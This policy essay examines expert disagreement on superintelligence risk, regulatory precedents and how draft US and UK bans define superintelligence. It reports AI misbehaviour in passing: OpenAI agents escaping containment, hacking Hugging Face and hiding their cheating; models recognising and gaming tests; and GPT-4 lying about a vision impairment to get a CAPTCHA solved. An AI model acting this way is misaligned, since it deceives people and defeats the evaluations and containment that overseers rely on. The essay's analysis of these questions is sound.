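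The UN General Assembly created a more official body in August 2025, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity and are to summarise the evidence each year in a way that is relevant to policy without prescribing it. Their scope is wider and includes the benefits and social effects of AI, but not its military uses. Bengio and colleagues narrowed their own report to risks at the frontier partly to complement the panel's work. A government looking for an authority on scientific opinion might well turn to the UN panel, but nobody has asked the panel to certify that superintelligence is safe.

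Climate science has a better way to report how sure experts are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. It combines the two into a confidence level from very low to very high. Where it can estimate a probability, it uses fixed terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. In 2001 the panel judged it likely that greenhouse gases had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2007 it raised that to very likely. In 2013 it said human influence was extremely likely (at least 95%) to be the main cause, and in 2021 it called human influence on the climate unequivocal.

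Readers could follow the growing certainty because the words kept their meanings. AI has no equivalent scale yet. Authors using one would have to separate agreement from evidence, which are easy to confuse when the subject is a technology that does not exist. For example, experts might largely agree that no known method could control a superintelligence, while the evidence stayed limited because there is no superintelligence to test. The climate scale does not determine when governments should act. They adopted the UN climate convention in 1992, nine years before the panel reached "likely".

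### What experts agree on and what they dispute

Experts widely agree that no known method reliably controls AI systems far more capable than people. Bengio and colleagues call alignment "an open scientific problem" and write that it is unclear whether existing research will be enough as systems improve. One example of this research is scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. Casper and Mindermann warn that the main techniques might not work on superhuman systems, and that nobody has verified the supervising systems. Engineers can put numerical limits on how often a jet engine or a nuclear reactor will fail, but comparable methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the most capable AI models.

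The disagreement begins when people estimate how much harm will follow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an attempt to resolve the differences between 22 people with opposing views. The worried experts put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Weeks of discussion barely moved either group. Such estimates depend heavily on who is asked. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100 was 25% among 59 people at a 2026 meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, but many of them had chosen their careers because they thought the risk was high.

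The gap was even wider in the debate Shapira hosted between Dean Ball and Tegmark. Ball put the chance of doom at about 0.01%, a figure he later disowned, and Tegmark put it at over 90%, roughly nine thousand times as high.

| Who answered | What they were estimating | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or a similar outcome from AI | 5% (10% on one wording) |
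| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, 2026 | AI-related catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Worried experts in the adversarial collaboration | AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration | The same | 0.12% |
| People at the 2026 AI safety meeting | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
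| Dean Ball | AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people | About 0.01% (later disowned) |
| Max Tegmark | People lose control of AI, if governments set up nothing like a drug regulator for it | Over 90% |

Ball and Tegmark were answering different questions. Ball was estimating the chance that AI systems take over and kill large numbers of people, and he said that other bad outcomes were far more plausible. Tegmark was estimating the chance that people lose control, whether or not they die, in a world where a company could legally release a superintelligence and worry about lawsuits afterwards. He was "quite optimistic" overall because he expected governments to step in. He based his figure partly on a calculation with three students at MIT, in which scalable oversight failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. Ball relied on his expectations that none of the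 leading companies would release a model that seemed capable of overthrowing the US government and that society would adapt.

Tegmark and Ball would probably still be far apart if they had answered the same question, but the gap would be smaller and easier to investigate. Tegmark's calculation depends on how well oversight methods work, which researchers can test on weaker systems. Ball's confidence depends on how companies behave under competitive pressure, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that. A survey of scientists would therefore mix technical judgments with guesses about business and politics.

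Experts also disagree about timing. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defined this as AI that outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a reasonable cost. Assuming that point comes before 2100, the median expert's best guess was 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Someone who expects the technology in the 2060s has less reason to support a prohibition now, even if she thinks it will be extremely dangerous.

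There is even less sign of agreement on a remedy. Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and Casper and Mindermann exclude policy from their subject. In *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal report on a 2026 survey of foreign policy experts by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. Only 5% expected domestic institutions such as courts and regulators to keep up with AI, but the experts split over whether a few actors (46%) or dozens of states and other groups (54%) will be able to build the most advanced systems by 2035. A ban would be far harder to enforce if dozens could build these systems, so people who agree that governments are failing may still disagree about whether a ban would help.

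### Safety nobody has shown and danger nobody has measured

Suppose nobody has tested how much weight a town's footbridge can carry. The town's engineers may all agree that nobody has shown it can hold a lorry, even if some of them think it probably could. But the town council could not truthfully announce that its engineers agree the bridge is safe for lorries.

AI researchers are in much the same position. They broadly agree that nobody has shown how to control a superintelligence. Someone can accept this and still put the risk at a fraction of a percent, as the sceptical forecasters did, so it doesn't amount to agreement that the danger is high. It also isn't agreement that superintelligence will be safe, which the 2025 statement requires before anyone lifts the prohibition.

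People who cite expert opinion often shift from one of these claims to another. In the debate, Tegmark said there was "broad scientific consensus" that the control problem remains unsolved, and the evidence supports him. His stronger claim that "experts want to ban it", which Hardin quotes, is true of some experts, including many famous ones, but no survey or joint report has found it to be the general view. Opponents of a ban make the opposite mistake if they take the lack of agreement about extinction to mean that scientists think the technology is safe.

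How expert disagreement affects policy depends on who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2025 statement, disagreement keeps the prohibition on superintelligence in place. If governments instead had to wait for a consensus that superintelligence is dangerous before restricting it, the same disagreement would leave companies free to build it. Legislators have to decide who bears that burden, and they can't settle the question by surveying scientists.

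### Whether to wait for better evidence

Researchers who study AI policy have also debated how much evidence a government should have before it acts. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), published in *Science*, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argue that policy should rest on scientific understanding rather than on hype or speculation. They acknowledge that the evidence is thin and want governments to help produce more of it, for example by requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, protecting outside researchers who test models, and monitoring harm after release.

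Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell warn in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demands for evidence can become a way to delay action. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more research while evidence of harm was accumulating. A high standard of proof also biases policy towards risks that are easy to measure over those that are new or hard to study. Casper and his co-authors propose 15 regulatory goals to help governments find and study risks, and want regulators to pursue these goals before the evidence of harm is conclusive.

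The two groups have more in common than the titles suggest. Both want governments to make companies disclose more and to give outsiders better access, and Bommasani and Casper were both in the writing group of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. But Bommasani and colleagues are more worried about rules with no good basis, whereas Casper and his co-authors are more worried about risks that governments neglect while they wait for proof.

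Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". In the debate with Tegmark, Ball gave US drug regulation as an example of entrenchment. He argued that the regulator built its system around trials on large populations, that many modern treatments need to suit a single patient, and that the companies and officials who depend on the old system make it hard to change. Tegmark replied that once a superintelligence has taken over, it will be too late to regulate it.

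Waiting is a good policy when better evidence is on its way and mistakes are reversible. Both conditions often hold for ordinary harms from AI, such as fraud or faulty advice. But loss of control is irreversible by definition, and better evidence about it may not be on its way. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release. More testing might then produce more reassuring results without making anyone safer. This strengthens the case for laws that give outside researchers access to the models now, which both groups support. It does not show that a ban is the right response, because a ban also has drawbacks that nobody has measured.

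### The poll behind "public buy-in"

The 2025 statement's other condition, "strong public buy-in", is easier to measure. In the Future of Life Institute's US poll, 64% wanted to wait for scientific agreement and 5% supported the status quo, and Hardin reports that 73% wanted robust regulation of AI. These results suggest that most Americans share the statement's position. The institute was campaigning for that position when it released the poll, so a legislator would want a similar result from an independent pollster.

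The poll does not support Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The release reports no question with that result. If he counted everyone outside the 5%, his total includes people who did not endorse the statement's condition, and they make up at least 31% of those polled. Some of them may oppose unregulated development but not a race, because they want companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible under sensible safety rules.

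The 64% shows how many people want to wait, not how many would consent to superintelligence afterwards, so it doesn't measure buy-in either. Most of those polled made their answer depend on what scientists conclude. Some of them would presumably accept superintelligence after a scientific consensus and others would not, and a pollster could find out how many only by asking again at that point.

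## How other safety laws turn broad language into decisions

Safety laws are often as loosely worded as the Statement on Superintelligence. In 1954 Congress told nuclear power regulators to provide "adequate protection" to the public without defining the phrase, and officials have licensed reactors under it ever since. Such phrases work because a named body applies them, applicants must submit evidence, and sometimes there is a number to compare that evidence with. This system usually takes years to set up. Tegmark and Ball both relied on such precedents in their debate, and some of what they said was wrong.

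### Food ingredients that experts recognise as safe

The closest precedent for a law that depends on scientific consensus is a 1958 food law. Congress required manufacturers to get approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before adding new substances to food, but exempted any substance "generally recognized" as safe (GRAS), such as salt or vinegar.

The statute settles some of what the 2025 statement leaves open. Experts must be "qualified by scientific training and experience to evaluate" a substance's safety, and they judge it only for its intended use. The FDA defines safety in its regulations as a reasonable certainty of no harm, and acknowledges that nobody can prove a substance absolutely harmless. According to the economic analysis in FDA's *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe*, all the data needed to establish safety must also be public. An AI company that kept its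 test results confidential could not meet a standard like this, even if the results were good.

The experts do not have to be unanimous, and the FDA can find that a consensus has ended. In 2015 it determined that qualified experts no longer agreed that partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat, were safe to use in food. It gave manufacturers three years to remove them. An agency can therefore attach legal consequences to the state of scientific opinion, at least when it can draw on decades of research, as the FDA could with heart disease.

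The system's weakness is that a manufacturer can decide for itself that experts agree a substance is safe, and start selling it without telling the FDA. Since 1998 companies have been able to send the agency a voluntary notice. By March 2025 it had filed 1,309 of these and completed its review of 1,215. It had no questions about 961, stopped evaluating 231 at the company's request, and found the evidence insufficient in only 23. The FDA assumes that another 1,000 to 3,000 substances are in use based only on the manufacturer's own judgment. The agency may hear of a problem only after people fall ill. In 2022, for example, nearly 400 people reported illness after eating a frozen meal that contained tara flour, and the FDA later concluded that the flour did not qualify as GRAS.

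Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA in March 2025 to explore ending self-certification, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA’s Proposed Self-GRAS Rule May Take Ingredients Off the Table* (2026). The agency proposed compulsory notices in August 2026. But AGG's *Self-GRAS No More?* notes that notices would still not be approval, because companies could keep selling a substance while the FDA reviewed it.

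Inspectors check a sandwich shop's kitchen, but an ingredient in the bread may have reached the market on its maker's own judgment. This complicates Tegmark's line that the United States regulates sandwiches more than superintelligence. US carmakers also certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, contrary to his claim to Ball that companies selling cars always have to satisfy independent scientists first.

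Food law also differs from the 2025 statement because it uses consensus only to let companies skip FDA approval. A manufacturer whose ingredient isn't generally recognised as safe can still apply for that approval. The statement provides for no regulator to decide the matter if scientists continue to disagree.

### Dangerous interference with the climate

In the 1992 UN climate convention, governments set the objective of stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", where "anthropogenic" means caused by people. The convention mentions considerations such as food production and the ability of ecosystems to adapt, but it doesn't specify that level.

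The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left governments to decide how much warming was dangerous, rather than proposing a limit itself. Its 2001 report described what different amounts of warming would probably do, and called decisions about what is dangerous "value judgments determined through socio-political processes". Scientists could estimate how many coral reefs would die at two degrees of warming, but they had no special authority to decide whether that loss was acceptable.

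European environment ministers adopted a limit of 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures in 1996. The world's governments took it up in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009 and formally agreed to it in Cancún a year later. Small island states wanted 1.5°C, since some of them might not survive 2°C. After a two-year review in which governments questioned scientists about both figures, the Paris Agreement of 2015 set the aim of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

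It took 23 years to get from the phrase to these numbers, and the result is still not a rule that a court could apply to a polluter. Each country chooses its own emissions target and faces no penalty for missing it. The agreement also doesn't specify how many years of temperatures to average before declaring that the world has passed a limit. The numbers are still useful because researchers can calculate how far the combined national pledges fall short of them. Someone who wants "safely and controllably" to become a test should expect scientists to estimate the risk and governments to choose the acceptable level.

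### Nuclear reactors and the 1 in 10,000 figure

When Congress required adequate protection in 1954, nobody could calculate how likely a serious reactor accident was. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025, regulators instead assumed that certain severe accidents would happen and made pessimistic guesses about the consequences. They then required several layers of protection, including a containment building and a site away from large populations, without directly addressing how safe is safe enough.

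In 1975, engineers published the first method for calculating a reactor's overall risk. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 made the question urgent, and in 1983 the commission adopted numerical objectives for a two-year trial. One was that the chance of a large-scale core melt should normally be below 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. If all of the roughly 95 US reactors were exactly at that limit, the country could expect about one such melt a century.

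The final 1986 policy left this figure out. It stated two goals in words. The first was that nuclear plants should bring no significant additional risk to anyone's life or health. The policy then made the goals more precise with two numerical limits. For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk from all other causes. The policy "was not a regulation", as the NRC later wrote, but it influenced many regulatory decisions.

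In 1990 the commissioners returned to the 1 in 10,000 figure and called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for judging their rules on accident prevention. But they wrote in the same decision that the calculations were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. In 2000 the NRC rejected a proposal from its safety advisers to make the figure a fundamental goal.

Tegmark was therefore wrong about the law when he told Ball that a company must demonstrate a meltdown risk of less than one in 10,000 years "to even get permission to start building". NRC staff do use that figure when they assess changes to plants, but it is a benchmark in policy and guidance. In the debate, which Shapira hosted, Ball replied that the practice is "considerably more complicated" and depends on guidelines that push companies towards some technologies and away from others, and the NRC's history supports him.

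The commission presumes that a plant gives adequate protection if it complies with the regulations, and it can demand more if it learns of a new hazard. Its safety advisers suggested using the goals to check whether the plants licensed under the regulations are safe enough as a group. It is sensible to apply the goals to the regulations rather than to individual plants, because a single plant's calculated risk may be badly wrong, but the estimates for a whole fleet can still show that the rules are too weak.

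The NRC's 1986 policy also proposed that the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material should be below one in a million per reactor per year, but it didn't define a large release. Staff worked on a definition for years. They gave up in 1993, after concluding that any definition, combined with that frequency, would be several orders of magnitude stricter than the commission's own health objectives. A drafter who sets a maximum probability for "loss of control" before defining it could run into the same problem.

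The latest reactor rule, Part 53, took effect on 29 April 2026 and is the first new licensing framework since 1989, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). Older rules were designed mainly for reactors cooled by ordinary water, so developers of other types needed exemptions. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that the new rule is optional and gives these developers far more freedom, which is closer to what Tegmark described. For the accidents that a plant's safety systems must be designed to handle, the rule sets a radiation limit of 25 rem over two hours at the edge of the site's exclusion area, five times what a nuclear worker may receive in a year. For other accidents, applicants must show an appropriate level of safety using risk measures "acceptable to the NRC". They have to consult guidance such as the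 NRC's draft *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* to find out what is acceptable.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is still replacing broad phrases with more specific ones. In 2026 it proposed dropping the principle that radiation doses should be "as low as reasonably achievable" in favour of a "less-subjective" approach, while keeping the phrase "adequate protection".

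### Aircraft and the one-in-a-billion target

A 1970 Federal Aviation Administration rule required any failure that would prevent a large aircraft from flying and landing safely to be "extremely improbable". The agency's 1982 guidance put this at a chance of about one in a billion per hour of flight.

The number came from accident records. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of these were due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Engineers wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one accident from system failures per ten million hours. They then assumed, somewhat arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible failures of this kind, and divided the allowance equally among them:

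1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The target applies to each type of catastrophic failure separately, so an aircraft that meets it may still crash more often than once in a billion hours.

Nobody can confirm by flying that an aircraft meets the target, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Manufacturers measure how often components fail and use those rates to calculate the overall risk. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, and either one is enough to fly the aircraft, both will fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. This holds only if the failures are independent, and a single fault in shared software could disable both systems together.

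Ball said that the FAA does not make a manufacturer prove that a plane won't crash, and instead wants affirmative statements about its subsystems, down to the chemistry of a turbine blade. This is mostly right, since much of the evidence concerns components and systems, and the one-in-a-billion figure comes from guidance. But the FAA also certifies the complete aircraft after flight tests, and its regulations require the agency to find that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe". This is the kind of negative finding that Ball said regulators generally don't ask for.

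The calculations are also only as good as their assumptions. Boeing's safety analysis for the 737 MAX assumed that pilots would respond correctly within seconds if a flight-control program pushed the nose down by mistake, so it did not classify this failure as catastrophic. The program could act on a single faulty sensor reading. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf had done much of the certification, a milder form of the self-certification that food companies are allowed.

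### Drugs and the evidence from trials

Since 1938, US law has required companies to submit evidence that a new drug is safe before they sell it. At first, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1962, Congress made companies wait for approval and required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In 1970, the FDA specified what these investigations must include, such as a suitable comparison group and steps to reduce bias. The FDA did this only eight years after the law passed, partly because researchers already knew how to run controlled trials.

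The statute sets no maximum rate of side effects. FDA reviewers weigh a drug's benefits against its harms for a particular group of patients, so they may accept severe side effects in a cancer treatment that they would not accept in a headache pill. But they usually expect a trial to meet the statistical convention that a result as strong as the one observed would occur less than 5% of the time if the drug did nothing.

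Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in many countries prescribed for morning sickness. He said it caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. But the FDA never approved it for morning sickness, and it counted 17 affected children in the United States. The worldwide total was probably a little over 10,000. The American cases occurred partly because the law then let the manufacturer give doctors more than 2.5 million tablets in the name of research.

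The actual history supports Tegmark's argument better than his version does. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, held up the thalidomide application from 1960 because the safety data were poor, and she later asked about signs of nerve damage. The link to birth defects became public only in November 1961. A general requirement to show safety had therefore kept the drug off the market before anyone at the agency knew of its worst harm. Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI" to work the same way.

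| Field and phrase | Who decides | Main evidence | Number | Time from phrase to working test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food: "generally recognized as safe" (1958) | The manufacturer, unless the FDA objects | Public studies and expert opinion | None in general | Usable at once; 40 years until the present notices began |
| Climate: "dangerous anthropogenic interference" (1992) | Governments, by agreement | Scientific assessments | Well below 2°C, aiming for 1.5°C | 23 years |
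| Nuclear: "adequate protection" (1954) | NRC | Compliance with regulations, plus risk calculations | Core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, as a benchmark | 32 years to the safety goals, 36 to the benchmark |
| Aircraft: "extremely improbable" (1970) | FAA, with help from manufacturers' staff | Tests, component failure rates and calculations | About 1 in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic failure | 12 years |
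| Drugs: "substantial evidence" (1962) | FDA | Controlled trials | None in the statute | 8 years |

### How vague a US law can be

Under the vagueness doctrine, the US Constitution requires a criminal law to give fair notice of what it forbids. In 1921 the Supreme Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities, because sellers could not know which prices were illegal. Five years later the court said that a law is too vague if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning". Judges tolerate more vagueness when the penalties are civil and when businesses can ask a regulator for clarification in advance.

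A law that sent people to prison for developing superintelligence before there was broad scientific consensus would be vulnerable to challenge under this doctrine, because an engineer would have to guess whether her project counted as superintelligence and whether enough scientists agreed. Nuclear law avoids this problem by making it a crime to operate a reactor without a licence. The commission applies the vague standard of "adequate protection" when it decides whether to grant the licence, and operators know whether they have one. An AI law could do the same if it made clear which projects needed a licence.

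Congress also has to decide who interprets its wording. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, which dates from 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overturned the doctrine in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what an ambiguous law means, and they may consider the agency's view but don't have to follow it.

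If Congress copied the 2025 sentence into a statute and said nothing more, the courts would ultimately decide what "broad scientific consensus" means. But the ruling still lets Congress authorise an agency to define a term. One of the court's examples was a law on reporting any "substantial safety hazard" at nuclear facilities, a phrase the law leaves the NRC to define by regulation. Judges also still generally defer to agencies on questions of fact, such as what a set of test results shows. A drafter can therefore keep the broad phrase, as long as the statute names an agency and expressly tells it to define the phrase. The authorisation would also need to be explicit because the Supreme Court held in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance, and halting the development of superintelligence would surely be such a decision.

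Kelley Drye's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* predicts a debate over whether the FDA has the authority to require notices at all, and AGG expects a significant legal challenge. Congress did not provide for notices when it wrote the exemption in 1958, so a court may have to decide, nearly seven decades later, whether the agency can make companies report what they put in food.

### What frontier AI lacks

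Regulators in the older fields could usually learn from failures. The aviation target came from millions of hours of flight, and nuclear engineers could count broken pumps and valves even when they had no core melts to study. AI developers have plenty of records of chatbots giving bad advice, but none of superintelligence going wrong, and companies replace their models so quickly that data on one may be little help in judging the next. The calculation that makes aircraft look safe would also be hard to copy, because an AI model and the model supervising it may share blind spots and fail together if they had similar training.

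Early nuclear regulators had little failure data either, and they managed for two decades with thick walls and remote sites. Distance doesn't protect people from an AI model, because software can be copied in minutes. Developers can confine a model to a secure facility while they test it, but most of its commercial value comes from giving millions of people access.

The older laws also judge a product for a particular use. Experts recognise a food ingredient as safe at a certain level in certain foods, and the FDA approves a drug for a named condition. Companies, however, sell the same AI model to schoolchildren, programmers and biologists. In the debate, Ball asked what anyone could affirm about the safety of systems that are "by their very nature extremely general". He also doubted that politicians would keep a regulator's powers over such systems narrow. A law could still require proof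 that a model does not pose specific dangers, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, but that proof would not show that the model was safe in general.

There is also no agreed measure of harm from AI. Climate negotiators could argue over degrees of warming, and nuclear regulators over deaths and radiation doses. Deaths from AI could be counted too, but nobody has a unit for how far people have lost control of a system, or a way to add that to fraud and lost jobs. Regulators tend to neglect what they can't measure well. After Chernobyl made large areas of farmland unusable, NRC staff considered a safety goal for contaminated land in 1997 and again in 2000. They recommended against a numerical goal, partly because their tools for estimating such damage were too weak, and the commission's safety goals still cover only risks to life and health.

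## Defining the AI systems a rule would cover

A rule about superintelligence has to identify the systems it covers before anyone has built the most dangerous ones. Drafters have tried comparing a system's abilities with people's, describing the harm it could cause, listing the warning signs it might show, and setting a limit on the computing power used to train it. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, uses all four methods. Its full text is now public as Senate bill S. 5493.

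### Comparing AI with people

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that sponsors Sanders and Casar released three weeks before their bill, defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. The definition also covers any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level.

The wording seems to have become stricter by the time the bill was introduced. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, and Roll Call also reported that it must exceed human cognition. A system that only equalled people would have met the earlier definition but not the bill's.

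"Human performance" could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. The choice matters a great deal because nobody is good at most things. A surgeon may know no Portuguese and no tax law, so a system that was merely competent at everything would outperform her in most domains. The preface to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence avoids this problem by requiring AI to outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, but only an extraordinarily powerful system would meet that definition.

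Dean Ball thinks any definition of this kind would ban things people want. In the debate Shapira hosted, he asked listeners to imagine a system that had solved all the open problems in mathematics and made a century of scientific progress in five or ten years. It would be better than anyone at legal reasoning and coding, and would be speeding up AI research. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and did not think it would pose the dangers that Max Tegmark feared. But he could not see how a statute would ban superintelligence without banning this system too. He thought legislators would in practice ban whichever model first frightened them, perhaps allowing GPT-6 and then deciding that GPT-7 was too scary.

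Part of what Ball imagined has happened within about a year: AI is now speeding up AI research. According to Reason, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speedup came from using AI in research and development.

This supports Ball's argument that a broad definition based on ability would cover useful systems, but it gives less support to his view that such systems would be safe. He counts faster AI research among the benefits of his imaginary system, while Sanders and Casar put the same ability first on their list of warning signs. Tegmark traces their concern to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in the 1960s about machines that could improve themselves. Estimates like METR's cannot settle this disagreement, because it is about what happens after AI takes over most of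 the work of improving AI.

A definition based on ability at least excludes narrow tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold does this far better than any person, but it does nothing else. Tegmark wants companies to keep building tools like this.

A drafter could make an ability definition more precise by attaching a score. Tegmark helped write a proposal, led by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, for measuring how close a model is to artificial general intelligence (AGI). GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A law might ban anything above some percentage, but a score of 100% means roughly the abilities of a well-educated adult, well short of superintelligence. Developers could also stay under the limit by improving everything except one component, such as long-term memory, which Tegmark gave as an example of what the models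 of 2025 lacked.

### Describing the harm

The other half of the US bill's definition covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. In their summary, Sanders and Casar gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. The meaning of "overthrowing" is fairly clear, but "undermining" is vague enough that people often accuse newspapers and foreign broadcasters of doing it.

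A British bill relies entirely on a definition of this type. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill a few weeks before Sanders and Casar introduced theirs. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it with help from a parliamentary lawyer, Daniel Greenberg, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The bill would ban the development of AI that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" human authorities. It would also commit the government to seeking an international agreement to prohibit such systems and restrict their precursors, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Security Bill*.

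This definition does not mention intelligence. A program that could only disable police and army networks might be covered, while a system more intelligent than any human would not be if the authorities could always stop it. That makes sense if the danger is loss of control. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that Sobel told Parliament a superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". The law firm adds that bills from individual MPs very rarely become law.

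Sobel has also argued for an amendment with a narrower definition. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes it as covering AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". A system would have to be capable of all three. The word "autonomously" would also seem to leave out AI that did these things only on a person's orders, such as obedient AI that a general used to carry out a coup.

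The lawyer Katalina Hernandez (2025) thinks outcome definitions do not work at all. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, she considers proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. She argues that if the outcome determines whether a system is banned, the rule cannot apply until the outcome has happened, and extinction would leave nobody to enforce it. She accepts that courts handle fuzzy definitions every day. But while society survives a tragic mistake such as wrongly ruling a killing manslaughter rather than murder, it might not survive a mistake about an extinction-level system.

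Taken literally, her argument is too strong for these two bills. Both cover what a system *could* do, and a system can be capable of something before it has done it. But proving that capability would still be a serious problem. Suppose a prosecutor has to convince a court that a model could overthrow the US government, although it has never tried. The company's experts would say that it would fail at some step, and nobody can settle the argument by letting it attempt a real coup. The prosecutor could only show that the model can do some of the things a coup would require, such as breaking into computers, manipulating officials or copying itself to other machines. These are precursor capabilities, so the case would depend on them whatever definition the statute used.

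Instead of defining superintelligence, Tegmark proposed a law that names unacceptable harms. He described two versions during the debate, and only one meets Hernandez's objection. In one version, the law would "ban the outcomes that you don't want", such as AI overthrowing the government. That ban has the defect Hernandez describes, because it applies only after the government has fallen. In the other version, a company must show that its system will not cause the named harms before releasing it. This rule applies before the harm occurs. It also addresses the problem of proof, because doubtful cases count against the company and the prosecutor no longer has to prove what the system could do.

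However, the second version still needs a way to decide who has to apply. Tegmark suggested that the requirement cover any system that "plausible experts think could cause harm". Some expert could say that about almost any software, including a spam filter that deletes emails about hospital appointments. His proposal therefore removes the need to define superintelligence, but someone would still have to define which systems must go to the regulator.

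A check before release may also come too late. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. They hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers to their assignment, and they tried to hide their cheating. The agents caused this harm before anyone had asked whether they were fit for release. The US bill addresses this by requiring companies to submit plans to a new federal department before developing an advanced system, and to get the department's final approval before releasing it publicly.

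### Banning the warning signs

Hernandez proposes that legislators ban specific precursor capabilities. As illustrations, she suggests the ability of a system to copy itself without help, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically. Developers would be liable for building a system with a banned capability whatever they intended, a standard known as strict liability. She cites several existing laws that penalise risky situations even when no harm has occurred. European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has stolen any data, and American export rules penalise a firm for supplying restricted software without a licence, regardless of its intent.

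She also wants penalties that a company cannot treat as a business expense. She writes that multinationals legally avoid perhaps 80% of the tax they would otherwise owe, and that an AI company would look for similar gaps in a ban. Her model is nuclear arms control, which uses exact figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

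The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the first two figures as estimates of how much material might be enough for a bomb, so that its inspectors know how large a loss they must be able to detect. The missile figures come from an informal arrangement among exporting countries. None of these is quite the treaty ban she presents it as, but she is right about why such numbers help. Two inspectors can weigh the same plutonium and get the same answer, while two teams testing an AI model for deception may get different answers because they asked different questions or gave it different tools.

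The US bill takes the precursor approach but without the exact figures. According to Reason, it defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. The others include getting round restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design weapons, deception and self-modification. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of these traits, and the ban on deployment would cover a company's internal use.

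Some of the traits are very common. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 described a test in which the model asked a worker on a freelance site to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment. If the capacity to deceive humans is enough, chatbots have had this precursor since at least 2023.

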